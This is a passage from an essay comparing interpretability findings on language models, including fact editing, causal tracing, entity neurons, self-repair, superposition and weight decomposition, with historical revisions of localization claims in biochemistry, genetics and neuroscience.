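where *u* is a vector chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. When the Space Needle comes up, the block now puts out *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as intended. For any other input *j*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*)(*u*ᵀ*j*), so ROME uses a sample of Wikipedia text to choose a *u* that is small for typical inputs.

ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL made the new, false answer more likely than the true one in essentially every test case, and in 96 per cent of rewordings. For similar subjects, the model still favoured the true answer in 75 per cent of tests, compared with 78 per cent before the edit. After an edit saying that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. On average, edits carried over to new wordings best when they targeted the last word of the subject in the middle layers, the location that tracing had indicated.

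### Edits that worked in the wrong place

That agreement held for averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact, for 652 facts in GPT-J, a larger model with 28 layers. If a fact is stored where tracing locates it, an edit should work better there than elsewhere. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between the tracing results and how well edits worked was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 per cent.

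The test had a weakness. ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer the team tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the near-uniform success is also a problem for the simple reading, because tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where editors usually work, and edits inside that range rewrote them anyway. The team also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than about three percentage points of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained. It helped most when the edit, like the trace, started from a noisy subject.

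A successful edit shows that changing one part of a model can override its answer, but not that the answer came from that part. Similarly, methylene blue restored oxygen uptake in cyanide-poisoned tissue, though it isn't part of the cell. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some do, which is close to the conjecture that any middle block could store it. If that is right, editing cannot reveal which block a fact was in.

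Tracing is also sensitive to wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. In two sentences containing "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the model's ten most likely words by layer 3, probably because of an association between those two words that had little to do with the Space Needle. These are only a few examples, and the traces did converge on a broad region of the network, but they give reason to doubt that a single layer stores the fact.

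### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the answer reaches the last word of a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Information passes between words only through attention, so they blocked the last word from attending to selected earlier words, a few layers at a time.

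Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this drop came from blocking it in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the end of the sentence before information about the subject does.

They then translated the subject's list of numbers at that point into words by treating it as if it came from the last layer. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Silencing ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while silencing attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

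At this stage the right answer was only one of many associations. It ranked about 1,000th on average among the words associated with the subject just before attention moved it to the end of the sentence. There it ranked first, so attention does more than copy. In 68 per cent of queries, the right answer was the top word in the output of an attention step at the last word. In about 30 per cent of those steps in GPT-2 XL, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already paired the subject with the answer, so part of the storage was outside the feed-forward blocks.

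Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. Early feed-forward blocks enrich the subject with its associations, the relation reaches the last word, and attention heads use the relation to extract one association. The account has gaps, since translating lists into words is only an approximation, especially in early layers, and nearly a third of queries showed no extraction by attention. But it rests on several interventions whose results could have contradicted it. For example, if attention merely copied a finished answer, that answer should already have ranked near the top of the subject's list.

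The roles of feed-forward blocks and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT-type models fit the picture of early feed-forward blocks holding the associations, but that attention matters more than the feed-forward blocks in Qwen-based models.

### Cells for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of a single decisive neuron in a more careful form, looking for neurons tied to a subject instead of a fact. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that one nerve cell might represent a person's grandmother.

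To find a cell for Barack Obama, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and recorded every feed-forward neuron at the end of the name. They measured each neuron's activity relative to its activity on 399 general sentences, and scored it by

score = (average activity)² / (variation between phrases)

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly whatever is being asked. The researchers repeated this for 200 well-known people, places and works in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, 99 per cent of the top-scoring neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

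The first of two tests reversed a cell's activity and tripled its strength. With the Obama cell, the model's score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind. This intervention is harsher than removing the cell, because a reversed cell pushes the network away from the subject. The result shows that the cell can block access to the facts, but it is weaker evidence of how the network would perform without the cell.

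The second test supplied the cell's activity without the name. They asked "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average values of many subjects, and then set only the Obama cell to its usual Obama level or some multiple of it. They used 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the name present. A correct answer was among the model's top five guesses in 63.3 per cent of cases when they set the right cell, and in 1.8 per cent when they set no cell or another subject's cell. They chose the best of nine strengths for each subject, which probably inflates the result but is unlikely to explain such a large gap alone.

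Different forms of a name usually led to the same cell, as with misspellings of Obama's name, "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cell gives access to the subject's identity, not to a particular string of letters. But some different subjects on their list also share a cell, including Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Each pair ends in the same word, and they measured at the end of the name, so in these cases the cell may be responding to that word.

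The cells do not transfer well to other families of model:

| Model | Cells that passed the reversal test, of 200 | Of these, passed when supplied without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Of the 200 Qwen cells, 190 stayed the same after further training turned the model into a chat assistant. So in some models, a single neuron can be an access point for many facts about a famous subject, but the facts aren't stored in that neuron. The Obama cell gives access to facts about his spouse, and presumably his birthplace and party, only because the rest of the network can produce those facts once it has recognized him.

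### Two peaks across the layers

Entity cells are in early layers, knowledge neurons are in late layers, and causal tracing locates facts in middle layers. These results differ partly because researchers looked at different positions in the sentence. Dai and colleagues measured knowledge neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, while entity cells were found at the subject's name.

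A method that covers the whole sentence finds both. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built *attribution graphs* for 1,000 facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They replaced each feed-forward block with a stand-in trained to do the same job with only a few features active at a time. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer, directly or through later features, and discarded those that contributed little.

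The remaining features formed two peaks. One was in the early layers at the last word of the subject, and the other was in the middle to late layers at the last word of the sentence. These two words accounted for over 75 per cent of the features. This matches the first and last of the three steps fairly well. However, the graphs include features from the feed-forward blocks but none for attention heads, so they can't show how much of the extraction attention does.

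Many of the late features were general. When the model answered "Dutch" to questions about two different people's native languages, both answers drew on a feature in layer 19 associated with words such as "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic". That feature seems to help with any question about languages. Features specific to one person were mostly at the end of that person's name.

### What an edit does to the rest of the network

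The three steps also help explain why edits have side effects. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so a change to the block's output at "Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is located in the city of". ROME's key represents the subject and contains almost nothing about the relation.

In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many facts at once. They asked edited models a different question about the same subject. In 70 to 75 per cent of cases, the models favoured the new answer over the correct one. This is like a model favouring "Paris" when asked who designed the Space Needle, after an edit that moved it to Paris. For the same question about a different subject, this happened in about 20 per cent of cases.

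In the formula for ROME, *v* − *Wk* is what the edit writes, and *u* determines which inputs receive it. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, call these the write problem and the address problem, and argue that editing methods have neglected the second. After long series of ROME edits, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to the original question about 98 per cent of the time, but at most a fifth of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. *ALOE*'s method trains the address to exclude other questions about the same subject. It left at least 98 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged, but the model gave the new answer for only 22 to 47 per cent of rewordings of the original question. A narrower address protects neighbouring facts, but if it is too narrow, the model has only memorized the new answer to one sentence.

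Edits can also do more general damage. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that China is in Antarctica, and the model became about 50 times worse at predicting ordinary text, on a standard measure. This happens with ROME when the subject is a single word at the start of the sentence, and a published correction prevents it. Damage from repeated editing is harder to avoid. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models edited with MEMIT scored close to zero on general exams after about 2,000 edits. Their own method held up through 3,000 edits, but it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction when a question activates the right features.

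Even a successful edit may not replace the old fact. When Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born, words related to South Africa first appeared among its ten most likely words at layer 39. After an edit that changed the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. In this one example, the edited fact takes a different route through the network, so the edit looks more like an addition than a correction.

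Some of these failures appear less serious in newer models. Researchers had found that edits rarely carry over to questions that need a second step, such as what job a person's father held after an edit that changes who the father is. Ye and colleagues applied the same editing methods to recent chat models, asked such questions in an ordinary conversation, and found that a high proportion of edits did carry over. They attribute this to the models' ability to combine facts by reasoning. A model can first state in the conversation who the father is, then use that statement to work out his job, so the edit itself may be as crude as before.

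### From one place to several questions

Researchers have used "localized" for at least three claims about a fact. It can mean that someone can read the fact from a small part of the network, that intervening on a small part changes whether the model expresses it, or that changing a small set of weights rewrites it. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another, as the comparison of tracing with editing showed. The procedures answered different questions:

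| Procedure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing neurons at the blank | Which neurons make the answer more likely as it comes out? | A few in the upper layers of BERT |
| Restoring values after noise | Which values bring the answer back? | Mainly those in the middle layers at the end of the subject |
| Blocking attention | When does information reach the last word? | The relation first, then the subject |
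| Reversing or supplying an entity cell | Which neuron gives access to facts about this subject? | One in the early layers, for some subjects in some models |
| Rewriting weights | Where can a change override the answer? | Almost any layer except the last |

The first revision, like the one that replaced zymase, changed a direct localization into a complex one. The earlier account placed the fact in a few neurons or a middle block, but in the revised one different parts of the network recognize the subject, gather its associations and select one of them. The second revision redescribed the phenomenon. Asking where the fact is stored assumes that the network contains something like an entry reading "Space Needle, location, Seattle". In the newer account, the early layers produce a mixture of associations with the Space Needle, and "Seattle" becomes the answer only when the network uses the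 relation to select it.

Like the enzyme account in genetics, the three-step account explains some puzzling results, such as why knowledge neurons and entity cells turned up at opposite ends of the network, and why an edit aimed at one fact about a subject spills over into others. The account rests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now old and small. In Qwen models, attention seems to contribute more, and a network could also compensate for a silenced part or use one neuron for several purposes, so the steps may be divided differently in those models.

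## Which revisions recur in trained networks

Researchers first attributed a language model's recall of facts to a few neurons and later to several parts of the model, much as biochemists first attributed fermentation to one enzyme, zymase, and later to many. The table compares other revisions from biology and neuroscience with the nearest findings in networks. A similarity is close if researchers made the same mistake for the same kind of reason, and loose if only the results are alike.

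| Revision | Historical case | Nearest finding in networks | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part becomes several steps | Zymase | Recalling a fact, or completing a sentence with the right name, takes several steps | Close |
| Compensation hides a part's role | Nif in finches, red wheat | Removing three important attention heads does little harm | Close as an error, loose in its cause |
| One part serves several functions | Pleiotropy in flies | Units respond to unrelated things | Loose |
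| One function needs several parts | Epistasis in sweet peas and wheat | Joint ablations do more harm than separate ones add up to | Close |
| The list of functions was wrong | Gall's faculties | Networks can do without units selective for human categories | Loose |
| Two rival localizations are both partly right | Wieland and Warburg | Selective units matter for one category and little overall | Close |
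| The phenomenon is redescribed | Genes and enzymes | "Self-repair" becomes a release of opposition that was already there | Close, but recent |
| A sequence becomes an integrated system | The ATP loop in fermentation | One pass through a standard transformer has no loop | Absent within one pass |

### Several steps to complete a name

A good language model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three *name movers* then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Interpretability researchers call such a set of cooperating parts a *circuit*.

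The finished account of how the model completes the name is a complex localization, like the later accounts of fermentation. Its history differs because nobody had claimed that a single head did this. Engineers build transformers as a series of layers, so researchers expect steps from the outset and need only find out which parts perform them, whereas biochemists had to discover that fermentation had steps at all. The revision from one part to several therefore recurs most clearly in factual recall, where a claim about a few neurons came first.

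### Networks that make up for a loss

Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a *logit*. In the name task, GPT-2 small scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one on average. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads, which Wang's team had called backups, make up for the loss. Someone who judged the name movers by ablation alone would conclude that they hardly matter.

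McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same problem in factual recall. In a 7-billion-parameter model run on 1,209 prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output from other prompts. When they replaced a middle layer's output, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late feed-forward blocks that normally suppress the leading word suppressed it less. Wang's team had suspected that networks learn backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random units. McGrath's model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

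These were narrow tasks, and McGrath's team removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and its size varied widely from word to word, even for the same head. Removing a head sometimes raised the score above its original value.

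Part of the effect came from *normalization*, which involves no backup at all. Just before the output, the network divides its list of numbers by their overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the list, so the division enlarges everything that is left. If *r* is the ratio of the old size to the new one,

change in score = (*r* − 1) × old score + *r* × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the score was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrank the list enough to make *r* = 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the list's size offsets more than half of the loss from removing the head, even though no other part behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30 per cent of self-repair.

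Compensation misleads researchers in networks as it did in finches, but the cause is different. A finch's song region adjusted over hours and days after the loss of Nif. But a network's weights stay fixed during these experiments, so any mechanism that compensates for a missing attention head must already exist. Nilsson-Ehle's wheat is a better comparison because its spare genes for red grain were always active.

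Removing a backup head can do little damage while the head it replaces is still in place. Gong and colleagues measured the damage from removing each head in the intact model, and again after removing the name movers, then ranked the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, backups outranked other heads only 40 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the eight backup heads stand in for the name movers specifically, and don't just respond to any disturbance.

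### Shared units and joint effects

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, call *superposition* a central obstacle to localization in modern networks. In superposition, a network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons uses each neuron for several of them, so a single neuron may respond to unrelated things.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with two units. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity:

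A = (1, 0)  B = (−½, √3/2)  C = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by its value in that feature's pattern, adds the products, and sets a negative total to zero. When only A is present, the totals are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the readings are correct. When A and B are both present, the reading for each is only ½. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

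Removing the first unit eliminates A and reduces B and C to three quarters of their strength. Removing the second unit leaves A unchanged but makes B and C indistinguishable. Both ablations have orderly effects, but neither unit has a function that anyone could name.

Pleiotropy in flies, where one gene affects several traits, resembles a network unit that represents several features. But geneticists could often trace the affected traits to one job of the gene, such as a single reaction. When two features share a unit only because the network has too few units, the unit has no single job to find, so the researcher has to study patterns across units instead.

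Epistasis carries over much better. Geneticists and interpretability researchers can use the same sum:

interaction = damage from removing both − (damage from removing one + damage from removing the other)

The interaction between two genes is the effect of losing both minus the sum of the effects of losing each alone. In wheat, two genes can each make the grain red. Losing either has no effect and losing both removes the colour, so the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. In sweet peas, two genes are both needed for colour. Losing either removes the colour and losing both removes no more, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A positive interaction suggests parts that can substitute for each other, and a negative one suggests steps that are all necessary.

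In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so they behave like the wheat genes. Gong and colleagues prove that the increase they measure for a head equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those involving several heads at once. Such effects also occur outside language models. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites work in which removing pairs of neurons often had a larger effect than the sum of the single removals.

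### Selective units that seemed not to matter

Much early work on image classifiers looked for units that respond to one human-defined category, such as dogs or beds. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. Later ablation studies gave conflicting results on this, partly because removing one unit shows little if others duplicate it.

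Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (response to its best category − average response to the others) / (the sum of the two)

A unit whose average activation is 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. The team then trained networks with a penalty on high scores. In one network, selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. In another, the penalty raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The team also found that the penalty had mostly suppressed selectivity rather than moving it from single units to combinations of units.

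This is strong evidence that a network can learn the task without selective units, but the penalty produces a different network, so ordinary networks may still use theirs. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing selective units did more harm early in training than later, so they may help a network learn something it later does in other ways. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that removing a selective unit slightly improved performance, but networks with both selective and unselective units did best.

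The resemblance to Gall is loose. Gall's sense of property was probably not an operation that any brain performs, whereas a network trained to label dogs and beds does have to tell them apart by the end. The mistake was to expect each intermediate unit to stand for one of the final labels. Borrowed labels can also lead to a mistake closer to Gall's. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) applied a standard test for finding the human brain's areas for faces, scenes, bodies and words to 35 networks, and found selective units in every trained one. But the human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the networks' face units did not. Network units and a brain area can therefore both pass the test for face selectivity and still do different things.

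The dispute over importance ended much as the one between Wieland and Warburg did. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit selective for beds hardly changed overall accuracy, but that highly selective units were crucial for recognizing particular categories. Both can be true. If a network sorts images equally among 1,000 categories, and removing a unit lowers accuracy on one category by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Measuring overall accuracy missed the damage, just as Warburg's measurements of oxygen missed the enzymes that act on hydrogen. However, Leavitt and Morcos cite a finding that the category harmed is not always the one the unit is selective for.

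A similar compromise may be possible for the brain, where some researchers think special regions recognize faces and others think the whole visual system does. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learn from images without category labels. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words still emerged, and removing each kind impaired recognition in a different way. So specialized units can arise from general-purpose learning.

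### Self-repair redescribed

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing in a network reacts to damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests otherwise. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, each paired with a version that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two *core* neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the verdict. The team turned the true-or-false signal down by degrees instead of simply deleting these neurons, and at each setting measured how much various later units contributed to the right answer.

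For most units the results fell close to a straight line:

contribution = *b* + *gd*

Here *d* is the strength of the core's signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it normally favours the right one. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope *g* reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*. A counterweight usually opposes the core, and weakening the core also weakens this opposition, so the verdict degrades less than expected.

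Lines fitted to each unit's contributions at settings of 1, 0 and −1 predicted its contributions at ½ and −½ to within about 9 per cent of its range. A unit that switched on only after damage would not fit this pattern, because its contribution would stay flat and then bend. Other smooth curves might have predicted the contributions equally well, as the team acknowledges.

Gong and colleagues describe their backups as dormant, which seems to contradict this, but the formula can accommodate both. A unit with *b* = 2 and *g* = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model, when *d* = 1, and contributes 2 once the core's signal is gone. It would look dormant although its response to the core never changed. It is less certain that the backups in GPT-2 small work this way. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads of the name-completion circuit. Seven followed the line, all of them as counterweights,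 and three didn't.

Their account also explains why ablation results are so noisy. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false twin, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives *d* = −4, a signal for "false" four times as strong as the false statement produces. On the false statement, the same ablation makes the correct signal four times as strong as normal. An experimenter who sets neurons to zero therefore unknowingly changes the signal by a different amount for each sentence.

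The redescription of genes succeeded because chemists could use enzymes to get evidence that didn't depend on breeding, and because the new claim explained old puzzles and could have been proved wrong. This redescription does fairly well by the same standards. From the weights alone, the team calculated how well each later unit could read what the core writes, and the result correlated with the strength of the unit's slope in all four models, at between 0.55 and 0.82. But they studied a single task with a one-word answer, and chose units whose weights already favoured words for truth or falsity. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for ordinary text. The share probably depends on the task and on what the experimenter removes.

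### Integration without a loop

A single pass through a standard transformer has none of the feedback of an integrated system such as fermentation, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Yeast that loses its last fermentation enzyme soon stops oxidizing sugar, but silencing layer 18 can't alter anything in layer 17. McGrath and colleagues compare the late feed-forward blocks to negative feedback, but "cancellation" is a better word because these blocks can't affect the layer they counteract.

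McGrath's ablations also suggest that layers are fairly independent. Except for the one that compensated, the attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before. Simon's near-decomposability predicts this, at least for direct contributions to the next word.

Normalization is closer to integration, because each part's effect on the output depends on the total that all the parts produce. Michael Silberstein, in a sequel to a paper he wrote with Chemero, argues that global constraints like this violate decomposition and localization in most complex biological systems. In a transformer, the constraint is a short, known formula, and researchers can hold the total fixed while they test a part, so it is much less of an obstacle to decomposition and localization.

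When a model writes more than one word, it adds each word to the text and then processes the longer text. This creates a loop, because a late layer can influence an early layer at the next step. A model that reasons through a problem over several pages might well be an integrated system. The ablation experiments above mostly measured a single next word, so they could not have detected such integration. Training also makes the parts depend on each other, because it adjusts each weight to suit all the others, much as mitochondria and the cells around them adapted to one another. This adjustment stops when training ends.

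### Changing the unit of analysis

Some researchers have responded to superposition and shared work by no longer using neurons and heads as the parts to study. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) divide the weights themselves. They argue that a fact the network has learned, such as that the sky is blue, may be spread over many neurons in several layers and still be a single direction in the space of all the weights. They look for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. On three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one with superposition like the example of A, B and C, the method recovered the right components with small errors.

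In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They added the stricter condition that, for a given input, removing any combination of the unneeded components must leave the output unchanged. During training, a program searches for the combination whose removal is most likely to change the output. This addresses compensation, since a component that seems unnecessary only because another compensates for its loss should fail the condition when both are removed.

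Most of the components found in attention layers spanned several heads. One, which responds to certain forms of verbs like "is", works with another that responds to "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". No single head does this, so a search head by head would have found only fragments. The researchers also rewrote by hand part of what the model does when it predicts words for emotions, and the change was predictable. However, the model is tiny by current standards.

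The method assumes that networks are modular, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, because otherwise there would be nothing to find. A procedure designed to produce simple, separate components will produce some for any network, so the components are weak evidence that the network has parts. The checks on what happens when components are removed are much better evidence.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test that a network can fail. They split a classifier into one component per category, then reassemble the answers. The split counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

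- on the fifth of inputs where the original is least certain, the reassembled version disagrees with it at most 10 per cent of the time;
- no two components share more than half of their parts;
- each component is at least 30 per cent smaller than the original.

A language model that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories passed the test, with 5 per cent disagreement and at most 36 per cent overlap between components. The same kind of model failed on news stories in four categories, with 21 per cent disagreement. Two image classifiers failed under every split the team tried. One standard pruning method produced only 1 per cent disagreement on the encyclopedia entries, but its 14 components were nearly identical, overlapping by 99 per cent.

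Lee and colleagues conclude that language models decompose and image models don't, but one success in two attempts is weak support for the claim about language models. The failed attempts tried to divide a network by category, and an image classifier might still divide well into other parts, such as detectors of edges and textures that every category uses. Similarly, Liebig's scheme of nutrition failed because he had divided the activity wrongly, although animals do have many parts.

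### Localizations in networks that have held up

The name-completion circuit has held up in several further studies. Gong and colleagues confirmed its backup heads with a measure that doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divided all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and recovered the known kinds of head, with connections between them. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of the S-inhibition heads. This agreement is weaker evidence than a blind rediscovery would be, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. But the new method could have contradicted the old one, since removing the pair could have had no effect.

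Ahmad and colleagues found a very narrow localization in four models from different developers. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, but one or two of them account for more than half of the true-or-false verdict. The result is new, and nearly half of the effect lies elsewhere. The evidence for image units that matter for particular categories is older and comes from different laboratories and kinds of network. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing interpretable units altered what a network did.

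In these cases, as with the breathing centre and the order of genes, different methods agreed. The localized activities are also narrow, such as picking between two names or judging one statement. Nobody has localized anything as broad as reasoning or honesty nearly as well.

### Steps of inference taken from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues (November 2026) based a procedure with five principles on the ways neuroscientists learned to avoid reading too much into their results. They also warn that, under all five, every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

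1. Treat the chosen unit as a hypothesis. In one part of the monkey brain, researchers could still read details of the task from a population of cells after leaving out the selective ones, so the selective cells weren't the only place to look.
2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses. A scanner can detect what kind of object a person is seeing from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorize it.
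3. Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does. Silencing Nif in finches showed the first and misled people about the second.
4. Having found what the parts do, work out how they depend on one another.
5. Ask what stays the same when the conditions or the network change, and then reconsider the unit. Several studies have found that a circuit's overall method survives further training and changes in model size, while the particular heads that carry it out change.

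An experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits, cells on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. The two sides might hold the plan independently, redundantly, or only jointly. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. So either side can keep the plan and restore it to the other. Testing one side at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much, just as testing the name movers one at a time suggested that none of them did.

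These principles would have caught many of the errors in the table. Buchner treated his juice as one agent without testing that choice, and the name "knowledge neurons" blurs the difference between a part that matters and a part that stores knowledge. Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to say precisely what they are trying to explain. But their procedure loops back to the choice of unit and has no step for checking whether the phenomenon itself was misdescribed. A researcher looking for the parts that repair a damaged network could identify the right heads, show that the network uses them and map how they depend on the name movers. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, that researcher would have followed every step to explain a repair that doesn't happen.

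## Whether full access to a network removes the old causes of error

Gall had only skulls, Buchner had juice pressed from crushed cells, and Broca had two damaged brains that he could examine only after the patients had died. Researchers who study a neural network can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun an experiment with exactly the same result. The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that they can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs. It urges them to exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", because after decades of work, brilliant neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain.

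If the old mistakes came from poor access, they should now mostly disappear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list the same advantages but observe that networks remain hard to understand. They compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who can measure and move every atom but would still have to explain the weather.

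### Errors of access and other errors

In some of the historical cases, scientists went wrong because they couldn't observe or change the thing they were studying. In others, they would have gone wrong even with perfect instruments, because they were looking for the wrong thing or judging their results by a bad test.

| Case | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gall's bumps | He judged the brain by the skull | Poor access |
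| Broca's patients | Disease had damaged cortex and fibres together | Poor access |
| Flourens's birds and frogs | Surgery probably damaged more than he intended | Poor access |
| The missing compound in respiration | Grinding cells broke the membrane that keeps up the proton gradient | Poor access, and the wrong thing to look for |
| Gall's faculties | No single operation matches a "sense of property" | Wrong list of functions |
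| Hexosediphosphate in fermentation | A sensible rule excluded a true intermediate | Misleading test |
| Warburg's respiratory enzyme | He measured only the uptake of oxygen | Single kind of experiment |
| Unit characters | Breeders asked which factor makes a trait | Badly described phenomenon |

Researchers have since run experiments on systems to which they had complete access, which helps to show how many of these errors access prevents.

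### A chip with every transistor exposed

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their wiring accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using a few small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. Because engineers understand the chip at every level, Jonas and Kording could compare each method's findings with the right answer.

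They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". To imitate brain lesions, they took one transistor at a time, forced it to stay switched on, and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one too many.)

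Jonas and Kording call the finding of "Donkey Kong transistors" "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program may use. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain instruction while starting up, every transistor needed only for that instruction will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that also uses it.

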